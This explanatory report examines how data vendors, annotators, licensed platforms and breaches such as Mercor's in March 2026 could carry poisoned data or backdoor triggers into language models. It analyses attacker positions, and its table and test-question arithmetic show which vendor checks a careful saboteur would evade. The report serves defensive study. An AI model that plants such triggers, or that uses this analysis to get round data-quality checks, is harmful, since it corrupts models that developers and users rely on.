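# Data vendors, annotators and licensed platforms as routes for poisoned training data

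## How bought and licensed data enters a model

A large language model learns to produce text from examples. The companies that build the most capable models collect a great deal of text from the public web, license more from publishers and online platforms, and pay outside firms for material that hasn't been written yet, such as a tax lawyer's answer to a difficult question or a judgment about which of two chatbot replies is better. A data vendor is a firm that sells training data made or graded by people it recruits. Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI are among the best known. The people they recruit are called annotators, and they range from crowdworkers who click on the better reply to physicists who spend an afternoon on one problem.

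A company that buys or licenses training data relies on the work of people it has never met, stored on systems it does not run. Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker could do this through a vendor or licensed platform without breaking into the AI company. How much effect they could have depends on which file their text ends up in, who edits it afterwards, and what the training algorithm does with it.

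### From an annotator's screen to the training run

The workers' side of this trade is better documented than the buyers'. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, a former content marketer given the pseudonym Katya, followed a recruiter's advertisement to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her over her webcam. The job came with a contract, a background check and monitoring software for her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote the ideal answer and then a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. A task took hours, and the finished item went to other workers for review.

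Some workers write only the rubrics, or lists of criteria, and others grade the rubrics. Some write the ideal answer, called the "golden output", or write out every step towards it as if they were a chatbot thinking aloud. On Mercor's "world-building" projects, teams of professionals act out a workplace with its own email and calendars, and produce a hundred or more files about, for example, an invented mining company that is considering data centres. A different team then uses those files to write tasks that the model fails. Several people may therefore shape a single item, and none of them is employed by the customer.

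They also work in ordinary office software. Longreads (2026) excerpted an account by a contractor who typed rubrics into Airtable, an online database, and queued on a round-the-clock Zoom call to discuss tasks with a reviewer. An item can therefore be stored in several commercial services before anyone at the buying company opens it, and each service has its own list of people who can edit.

Vendors and customers check incoming data. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), the usual methods are measuring agreement between annotators on the same item, mixing in tasks with known answers, and retraining or filtering when quality drops. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural model answers sound in 47 languages, compared outside vendors' labels with those of its own experts and kept a separate quality report on each vendor. These methods are well suited to catching careless or confused work,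 which is what they were built for, but an annotator who answers honestly on all but a few chosen items would look like a good annotator. Preference judgments are even harder to check because, as *Users as Annotators* points out, there is often no true answer to compare them with.

Monitoring software also guarantees little about where a text came from, as an episode at Mercor suggests. The company's workers run a program called Insightful, which logs their activity to the second, partly to stop them from using AI to do the work. One retail specialist, whose time allowance per task had been cut from eight hours to three and a half, told the investigation that she switched Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a question they would fail. She then used another chatbot to make the result sound human. She did this to save time and was not trying to tamper with the model.

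After the vendor's review, the data goes to the customer, which may filter it again, mix it with other data and train on the result. Outsiders know little about these steps. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, examined Google's technical reports on its Gemini models and found no figure for the volume of human preference data, no statement on whether Google filtered it, and nothing specific about how Google screened or trained the people who supplied it.

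Annotators know less, and usually aren't told the customer's name, the training algorithm, the data mixture or which model will be trained. Managers told Katya only that she was working for "the client", and didn't explain the project's purpose. Projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers who work out the customer's identity from telling anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets workers describe the job only in general terms, as providing expertise in some field to a leading AI lab. A man who marked the start and end of speech in audio clips, to the millisecond, could only guess that he was helping a voice assistant to converse. This secrecy hinders an attacker who wants to target a particular company, but is much less of an obstacle to one willing to corrupt whichever model the data reaches.

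### What each purchase does to the model

The effect of a false example depends on the training stage that uses it. The table shows one subject, a tenant's dispute over a deposit, in five kinds of purchased data. All the examples are invented.

| Purchase | Small example | Training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed corpus | Ten years of threads from a housing forum | Pretraining |
| Demonstration | "Can my landlord keep my deposit to repaint the walls?", with a careful answer by a lawyer | Supervised fine-tuning |
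| Preference pair | Two model answers to that question, with a mark beside the one that separates ordinary wear from damage | Reward modelling or DPO |
| Grading rubric | Three points for separating wear from damage, two for asking where the tenant lives, minus four for an invented statute | Reinforcement learning with a model as grader |
| Reinforcement learning task | A lease, receipts and a bank statement; the model must work out the refund, and a program checks for the figure 1,140 | RLVR |

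Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model takes in a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then lowers −log p(actual next token | the tokens before it), which makes the actual next token more probable. This procedure does not check whether a passage is true or worth imitating, so training on a forum post full of bad legal advice makes its wording more probable, just as training on a textbook does.

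Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to answer questions rather than just continue text. The model learns to reproduce the answers in demonstration data, which pairs prompts with answers that people wrote. Training usually uses the same loss as in pretraining, computed only over the answer tokens. When the prompts are instructions, SFT is usually called instruction tuning. Demonstration data is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so each example makes up a much larger share of what the model learns from at this stage.

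Preference data works more indirectly. It consists of pairs of answers to one prompt, each pair with a label for the better answer, and its classic use is to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. If the scores of answers A and B are r(A) and r(B), the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

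Equal scores give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Training on a label that favours A shifts the scores towards A, and swapping the label shifts them towards the other answer. In the simplest version of this work, models write both answers and the annotator contributes a single bit, the choice between them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model in the annotators' place. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Most published studies of poisoned RLHF use proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which limits how far the model can move in one update. The usual set-up also charges a penalty for straying from the model as it stood before this stage. On average over prompts x and answers y, training maximises

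r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen earlier copy and β sets the size of the penalty. A false preference label thus has two hurdles to clear: it must change the reward model, and the altered reward model must in turn change the language model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the intermediate step. For each answer, it computes the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the frozen copy, and it trains the model to raise this ratio for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss for one pair is −log σ( β [ log ratio(preferred) − log ratio(rejected) ] ), where σ is the S-shaped function from the formula for P above. Every pair, including a bad one, directly affects the language model. With either method, a developer can have a model produce some or all of the labels, which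 is called AI feedback.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgment of quality with an automatic check. The model attempts a task many times, and a program checks each final answer, giving a reward of, say, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the steps that led to a reward more likely. The model never imitates the annotator's prose, but the annotator controls the task and the check, and a faulty check rewards whatever passes it, correct or not.

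This method worked first for software, because a program can test whether code runs. No program can test whether a financial analysis is good, and the Verge and New York Magazine investigation attributes the demand for rubrics to that gap. It reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in their field looks like. A language model typically applies the rubric and returns a score, so rubric training is intermediate between RLHF and RLVR. A bad line in a rubric affects every attempt the model makes at that task, so its writer has more influence than someone who labels a single pair.

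### Who sells to whom

Mercor earned $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents reported in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of roughly $360 million. According to the same documents, about 91% of the first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a summary of the same reporting.

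In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million funding round that valued the firm at $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Sacra, which publishes estimates for private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue was $3 billion at the end of October, up from $2 billion in June.

Its older rivals are of similar size. Scale AI told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million the year before (*Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026), though that total includes a growing business in applications for companies and governments. Surge AI had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Forbes figures reported in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025). The available figure for 2025, $1.4 billion, is less certain and comes from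 *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026). The many smaller vendors include Handshake AI, Micro1 and Snorkel AI, whose September 2026 fundraising is covered in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

Surge's clients include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which also head Mercor's client list, so a serious compromise of either vendor could in principle affect several competing models. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, and Forbes reported doubt about whether rival labs would keep entrusting their data to Scale. Scale AI (2026) maintains that its data business still serves the leading labs and did best in the second half of 2025.

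Vendors also buy from one another. According to Briefly's *Who's making the most money in AI?*, Scale asked Mercor, then in effect an automated staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. In an arrangement like that, the AI company that buys the data relies on vetting by a firm it may have no contract with.

It is hard to say how many people are involved, because the vendors count differently. Foody claims that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but the firm's figure for professionals working in a given week was about 30,000, according to 科技迷M. Scale advertises over 700,000 graduates, and Surge's founder says it has more than a million contractors. At the top end of pay, recruiters in October 2026 were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170, according to Bloomberg figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400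 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Those rates attract many applicants who have no interest in AI, so a malicious applicant would not stand out.

Data vendors are also moving into realistic training environments. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in, and Scale has announced a similar push. More of what the labs buy is therefore software with a scoring rule, which a reviewer cannot check just by reading it.

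### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Some poisoning changes a model's behaviour broadly, for instance by making it worse at a subject or more favourable to some product. A backdoor, by contrast, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, which may be a rare word, a phrase or some other feature of the text. Suppose an attacker adds demonstrations in which every question containing the made-up word "velquist" gets a confidently wrong legal answer. A model that learned this association would still answer ordinary legal questions well. Its developer would be unlikely to notice the backdoor in routine tests, since none of them contain the word.

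Poisoning experiments often report two numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of examples in a stated dataset that are poisoned. It depends heavily on which dataset is used, since 500 bad pairs are 1% of a preference set of 50,000 but a tiny fraction of all the model's training data. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 150 out of 200 such prompts produce the wrong legal answer, the rate is 75%.

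### Where an outsider could stand

Someone with one annotator account can change only what that account produces. A worker who writes both prompt and answer can plant a trigger and the response to it in the same item, but one who only compares model-written answers to prompts chosen by the customer cannot insert a trigger. That worker can only mislabel pairs that already contain a usable feature, such as a topic. At five minutes a pair, a forty-hour week yields 480 pairs, or about 0.5% of a set of 100,000, if every pair is poisoned and survives review. An annotator may also lose the work suddenly. The contractor in Longreads went through seven projects on four platforms in under three months, with no warning before each dismissal. A reviewer's account can affect more of the data because a reviewer passes or rejects the work of others.

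An attacker who controls many accounts can touch a larger share of the data. This also weakens checks based on agreement between annotators, since two or three of the attacker's accounts assigned to the same item can agree on the wrong label. Each account takes effort, because the attacker needs an identity that can pass an interview and a background check, and must then keep up acceptable work. Even with many accounts, the attacker cannot control items that honest annotators complete, and knows no more about who the customer is.

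A vendor's employee, or an intruder in its systems, could be in a far stronger position if they had write access, meaning they could change data before the customer trains on it. They could alter finished items after the last human review, choose the rows that best suit their purpose, and edit prompts, answers and labels together. They might also learn which customer a project serves. Someone who can only read or copy files can steal a great deal, including instructions and rubrics that would help in planning an attack, but cannot poison data with that access alone. This distinction matters for the intrusion at Mercor in March 2026. Even someone with full write access at a vendor loses control of the data at delivery, and cannot change the customer's own filters, data mixture or choice of algorithm.

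Anyone who can post on a licensed platform can write text containing a trigger, without getting a job or breaking into a system. The platform may license the same archive to more than one AI company. But the author has almost no control over how the post is used. They cannot attach a preference label or a score to it, moderators may delete it, and the buyer's filters may drop it. If it gets through, it contributes a few hundred tokens to a pretraining set of trillions, and the model still goes through SFT and reinforcement learning afterwards.

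## Impostors and fraudulent accounts on annotation platforms

To poison data as an annotator, an attacker must first get paid work from a vendor. Many people have gotten such work when they should not have. Some lacked the degree a project required, some used another person's account, and some submitted a chatbot's answers as their own. As far as anyone knows, they did it for the money, but a vendor that cannot tell who is writing its data would also have trouble spotting an attacker.

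### Scale AI's work for Google

The fullest account of this kind of fraud is a 2025 Inc. magazine report on internal Scale AI documents about a programme called Bulba Experts. "Bulba" was Scale's name for Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts in the relevant fields. Instead, according to Landymore's summary of the report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded it with spam, which the documents defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Landymore says the problem lasted 11 months, but the dates given, March 2023 and April 2024, are 13 months apart.

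The spammers were independent contractors who worked through Remotasks and Outlier, two platforms that Scale owns. The work often called for advanced degrees, but a former contributor said that many people on the project had none. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that nobody ran background checks or verified degrees. Arnold (2025), in *AI Management*, quotes the former contributor as saying that Scale had "no authentication at the beginning".

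Scale knew about the spam and tried to stop it. Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, which estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Staff were told in memos to turn away or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. The reviewers still could not keep up. The queue manager recalled that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single group, where they spammed every task. Many were paid for nonsense, and some whom Scale caught came back by disguising their location.

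Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to find and remove spam before anything reached a customer. Scale and the former workers could both be right about the spam, since paying for it means that the first check failed, but a later filter could still have caught it before delivery. Google has not disclosed in its technical reports whether it filtered the preference data it bought, so outsiders can't tell how much of the spam, if any, ended up in a model. Internal documents are good evidence that the spam existed, but the claims about missing background checks rest on former workers, whom Arnold advises readers to treat with some caution.

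For most of that period, a stranger with false credentials had a good chance of getting onto a project for a leading AI developer. Removal was often temporary. An outsider might not even have needed an account, because Scale ran some projects through public Google Docs. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, journalists reviewed 85 of these documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google work. Anyone with the link could open them, and some were editable. A person who altered an instruction manual could in principle have changed the answers of every honest annotator who followed it.

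### Accounts for sale

An account that has passed a platform's identity check is worth money. Outlier bases its pay on local norms, so an account registered in Canada or Spain earns much more than one registered in Kenya or India. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes a black market that exploits this difference. Sellers on Facebook and WhatsApp offer verified accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Some buyers take over an account outright, while some owners keep theirs, let someone in another country do the tasks, and split the pay.

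The reporters tried both to buy an account and to rent one out. Posing as a Spanish buyer, they paid $70 for an Outlier account, then another $30 when the seller demanded it. The seller asked for $50 more, and they never got the account. They then posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya, where Remotasks had operated on a large scale until March 2024, discussed the offer with them. One showed them a Canadian account and said he had worked on it the week before for half its earnings. Another provided images of his work on an Italian account. A third said he managed a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

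Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. Internal documents show that Scale had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

It is hard to say how many working accounts change hands. Sellers exaggerate, and some steal buyers' money, as the reporters found when they lost $100. One broker claimed to obtain ten false accounts a day, but nobody has confirmed this. One man's 40 blocked accounts are evidence of a trade, but also that the platform was catching people. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning many more people and was investigating the Facebook groups.

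AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work, and whether the trade could give malicious actors access to sensitive material. Outlier didn't answer either question directly, but said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that it watches behaviour on the platform in real time and investigates suspicious accounts.

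Account rental is a particular problem for defences that depend on identity checks, because the account owner has a genuine passport and has passed every check, but someone else does the work. The owner takes a share of the pay and has little reason to ask what the other person writes.

### Chatbots that do the annotator's work

Annotators can also use a language model to do their work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked a small group of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise abstracts of research papers. They recorded the workers' keystrokes and trained a classifier to separate human summaries from generated ones. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up with other colleagues, they estimated that around 30% did so when given no instructions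 about using one. Asking workers not to use a model and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half.

Those figures come from 2023 and from general crowdwork, so they are a poor guide to the share among today's highly paid specialists. But the problem has reached specialist vendors too. All the data companies strictly forbid the use of AI, according to 科技迷M, because they sell verified human expertise. Their staff describe screening out AI-generated material as a constant battle. Another reason for the ban is model collapse, the gradual decline in quality that researchers have seen when models train on the output of other models.

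The pressure to cheat comes partly from the terms of the work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of those with a time allowance for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The Mercor retail specialist who turned to ChatGPT had lost more than half of her time allowance.

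Chatbot use matters for poisoning because it means the vendor may sell text that the person it vetted did not write. A vendor that cannot tell an expert's paragraph from a chatbot's would also struggle to notice text supplied by a third party. Text classifiers cannot check preference labels, because the labels contain no text.

### False experts and false employees

Expert networks, which arrange paid conversations between investors and specialists, have begun to encounter more elaborate impostors. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reported in October that people were posing as AI experts to meet investor demand, some using deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of a person) and some using chatbots. Gemma Postlethwaite, chief executive of the expert network GLG, said that investors want "anybody who knows anything about AI". The networks have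 responded with extra screening, identity checks and questions designed to trip up an AI avatar.

These networks serve investors, so their experience is not evidence that deepfakes have got into annotation firms. But both kinds of business pay well for scarce expertise and often deal with experts only online. At Mercor, a program conducts the first interview, so if an avatar applied, that interview might involve no human.

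North Korea has placed workers in foreign companies on a much larger scale. Its government has IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities and collects much of what they earn. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, in a scheme that brought in over $17 million. Chapman kept the laptops that employers sent out so that the workers would seem to be in the United States. AI tools can help with such applications. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the company banned ChatGPT accounts associated with several suspected deceptive employment schemes for IT workers, whose operators had used its models to prepare supporting material.

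There seems to be no confirmed public case of a North Korean worker doing annotation under a false identity. The known schemes have concentrated on software and other IT jobs, where salaries are steady and a worker may get access to company systems. Annotation would be vulnerable to the same methods, since it is remote and vendors hire fast. Mercor once invited Katya, a worker it already knew, to sign a contract and join an induction call 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. An impostor working as an engineer at a vendor would be a greater danger to its customers than one working as an annotator, since an engineer might have write access.

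### What the checks can catch

Vendors separately check who someone is, what they know, and how they do the work, but none of these checks directly tests why the person wants the job.

Requiring an identity document ties an account to a real person, which makes it harder to register invented people and lets a platform recognise someone it has banned. Face matching compares the photograph on the document with a selfie or video of the applicant. Outlier uses a company called Persona for this, and Scale's privacy policy allows checks at sign-up and periodically afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Only the later checks help against rented accounts, because they can show that someone other than the owner is using the account, but they cannot detect this between checks.

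An AI interview tests whether applicants can talk about the field they claim to know. Mercor's AI interviewer, for example, asked an applicant named Katya specific questions about her CV. Such interviews are cheap enough to use on every applicant and should catch many who have no relevant background. Scale's degree requirement did not catch them when nobody verified the degrees. An interview is less useful for establishing who will do the work a month later.

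Screen monitoring lets platforms observe the work itself. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that software on some Outlier projects captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale says that contributors start this tool themselves and that it cannot record from the webcam or microphone. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, Scale workers described a program called Hubstaff that could screenshot the websites they visited. A source at Scale said the company used it to pay people accurately and not to "actively monitor" them. Captures can reveal a chatbot window or an idle worker, but a false answer typed by a competent person looks the same on screen as an honest one.

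Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. Chris, a television writer who works for Mercor, was afraid of losing his place on the project, so he switched off the tracking program while he read his instructions to appear faster, and kept working unpaid when he ran over his allotted time. If honest workers do this regularly, a gap in the tracking record is weak evidence of bad intent.

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each check would work against four kinds of worker. The last is a real specialist who works under their own name and falsifies a few chosen items.

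| Check | Unqualified spammer | Worker on a rented account | Expert who uses a chatbot | Expert who plants false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | If already banned | Rarely | No | No |
| Repeated face match | If already banned | Often | No | No |
| AI interview | Often | Only if the owner did not take it | Rarely | No |
| Screen monitoring | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Rarely |
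| Test questions | Usually | If the work is poor | If the chatbot is wrong | Rarely |
| Second reviewer | Usually, given enough time | If the work is poor | Sometimes | If the falsehood is obvious |

Test questions show why the last column is so weak. Suppose a vendor mixes ten comparisons with known answers into a worker's queue and requires eight correct ones. Someone who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of passing. An honest annotator who gets 90% of such items right has a 93% chance. An equally skilled saboteur who reverses a random 1% of answers has a 92% chance. A saboteur who falsifies only items on one topic has the same chance as the honest annotator, unless a test question is on that topic.

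A second reviewer can do better, because a person can notice when an answer is wrong in an odd way. But the reviewer needs time and relevant knowledge. The queue manager at Remotasks had too few colleagues even to deal with people who submitted garbage. Catching a subtle error in a physicist's solution takes another physicist, whom the vendor must also recruit and vet. Vendors can also search for suspicious patterns across many labels, though this checks the finished data rather than the person.

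### What the checks cost workers

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses Scale of collecting huge amounts of personal data and making workers undergo invasive biometric checks before they can earn money. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist at the research group DiPLab, which worked with noyb, argued that people in the EU would find this surveillance unacceptable in any other form of employment.

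Scale AI faces five GDPR complaints, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. Because Scale has no main establishment in the EU, no single national regulator takes the lead, as one usually would under the GDPR. The complaints accuse Outlier of letting outside companies track people while they work, putting them through repeated face checks by Persona, and leaving requests for copies of their own data unanswered.

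The tracking claim is the most detailed. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that up to 19 trackers monitor workers during their tasks, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file held enough data to reconstruct a video of a whole session. EconoTimes reports that the Dutch complaint contains a record of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which includes connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn and Google. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks someone is working on.

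Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters the next day. It said it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and make sure people get the right pay. It also denied selling contributors' personal data or using it to train customers' models. By early November no regulator had established any wrongdoing.

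Scale's argument that it collects personal data to prevent fraud is much stronger for some of the data than for the rest. Without an identity document and an image of the person's face, Scale could hardly tell whether an account's owner was still using it, and the trade in accounts shows that the problem is real. A recording of how someone types might conceivably help too. But Outlier's privacy policy also describes sharing personal information with advertising networks for marketing, which does nothing to keep impostors out.

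Even checks with a clear purpose can harm honest workers. According to Popular AI, screen captures may include other tabs, notifications, personal content and information about third parties. Scale says it normally deletes images after seven days, but it may keep video for 90 days and identity data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. An automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases based on a single image. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. Scale stressed consent in its public reply, but its monitoring notice relies on a different legal ground, the company's "legitimate interests", which regulators must weigh against workers' rights.

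Companies other than Outlier also ask for such data. *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026) covers a French report from October 2026 in which European workers who train AI models said they often had to share biometric data with their employers. More thorough vetting also leaves vendors holding more passports and face images, which are valuable to thieves. The intruders who broke into Mercor in March 2026 took identity records. Stolen records like these could help other impostors apply, so a check that protects one vendor may weaken checks elsewhere.

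The cruder methods affect whole groups. When Scale excluded contributors from Kenya or Pakistan, it shut out honest specialists as well as spammers, and gave both a reason to look for an account registered in another country.

### Fraud for pay and sabotage

Someone who cheats for money wants the most pay for the least work. Such workers do not care which items they get wrong, so their errors are usually spread over everything they submit. This can make a model worse, but it is an inefficient way to plant a particular behaviour. A saboteur would choose carefully which items to get wrong, and would have every reason to do the others well to keep the account. The Scale case is therefore good evidence that unvetted people could get in, but much weaker evidence that a saboteur could stay long enough, or produce enough bad labels, to change a model. Experiments on preference poisoning address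 that second question.

There appears to be no public case of someone taking an annotation job to poison a model and then doing so. The contributors to Bulba Experts, the Kenyan workers on rented accounts and the Mercor worker with her chatbots all had a financial motive. The evidence suggests that the North Korean IT workers did too in most cases, although the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had also stolen code and extorted their employers.

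The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A vendor that finds a false answer will probably record it as spam or carelessness and remove the worker, since it doesn't need to establish a motive. Contracts discourage workers from talking about projects, and neither vendors nor their customers have much to gain by announcing that someone corrupted their data. A successful backdoor might also go unnoticed until someone used its trigger. Even if a developer noticed strange behaviour, they would struggle to trace it to one worker's items in data bought from several vendors.

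The absence of publicly known attempts is weak evidence that none has taken place. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt had a one in ten chance of becoming public. Hearing of none would then reduce the odds that a single attempt had taken place by only a tenth. It would be stronger evidence that attempts are not common, because if there had been 20 independent ones, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be about 12%.

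## The Mercor breach of March 2026

An intruder in a vendor's systems might reach every annotator's work at once. In March 2026, intruders got into Mercor's systems and took personal data. They claim to have taken a great deal of other material too.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

The breach started two suppliers away from Mercor, with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. The developers of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, ran Trivy in the automated process that builds and tests their releases. Attackers had recently compromised Trivy. Willison (2026) thought this had probably let them steal LiteLLM's credentials for PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages. LiteLLM's maintainers also suspected Trivy but were still investigating at the time.

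The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's usual release process and uploaded their own packages, without changing the LiteLLM source code. The first package appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The added code searched each computer for database passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious packages were available. The maintainers say that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, add that PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. But according to *When security scanners become the weapon*, by the security firm Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the problem at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. Both could be right if FutureSearch had installed the package earlier. The maintainers' figure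 is probably better because they worked with PyPI on the removal, but they still advise anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 that day to check for the malicious versions.

The compromised versions of LiteLLM were available for 40 minutes, long enough to do a lot of damage. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, cites the security firm Snyk's estimate that LiteLLM is downloaded millions of times on a typical day. At three million a day, there would be about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes, although many would be of older, clean versions. FutureSearch noticed the attack because a bug made the malware copy itself until it crashed the researchers' system.

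Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" the attack had affected. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) listed Mercor as the first victim to come forward officially. The next step, in which the intruders used stolen credentials to enter Mercor's systems, is the least documented. No public account seems to explain which credential they used, what it allowed them to do, or how long they stayed.

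### What the thieves took

About a week after the malicious release, the extortion gang Lapsus$ named Mercor on its leak site and claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data. That included 939 gigabytes of source code, according to SANS Internet Storm Center. SecurityWeek reported that the gang was auctioning candidate profiles, user credentials, video interviews, keys and other secrets, and data from the company's private network. The samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

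The claimed total of four terabytes doesn't show how much training data the thieves got. Fortune equates one terabyte to about 1,000 hours of video, so recorded interviews could make up much of the total. A million preference pairs at four kilobytes each would take up only four gigabytes, a thousandth of the total.

It is also unclear who stole the data. The malicious LiteLLM release is usually attributed to a group called TeamPCP. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* finds that the evidence on Mercor also points to TeamPCP, despite the claims made under the Lapsus$ name. Researchers at the security firm Wiz think the two groups had begun to work together.

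Mercor has confirmed much less than Lapsus$ claimed. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts dated 25 June, Mercor said it had finished its investigation. It blamed the LiteLLM malware, told the experts that the incident had affected their personal information, and offered them credit monitoring. In the days after the breach, Mercor would not answer Fortune's specific questions about Lapsus$. Reports at the time that the thieves had also taken customers' datasets were unconfirmed.

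*Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis of two leaked sample files, alleges that Mercor paid a ransom to have the data taken down, but that the gang kept distributing samples and offering the full set to private bidders. The payment seems to be unconfirmed. If the allegation is true, unknown buyers may now hold the files.

### Customers and lawsuits

Meta paused all its work with Mercor while it investigated the breach. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) cites two sources who said the pause was indefinite, and a Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its users' data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts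 training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating.

The customers' publicly reported concern was that a rival that obtained Mercor's project files might learn what a developer was trying to teach its next model and how it judged the answers. No customer is reported to have asked publicly whether the data it had already received had been altered after the annotators wrote it.

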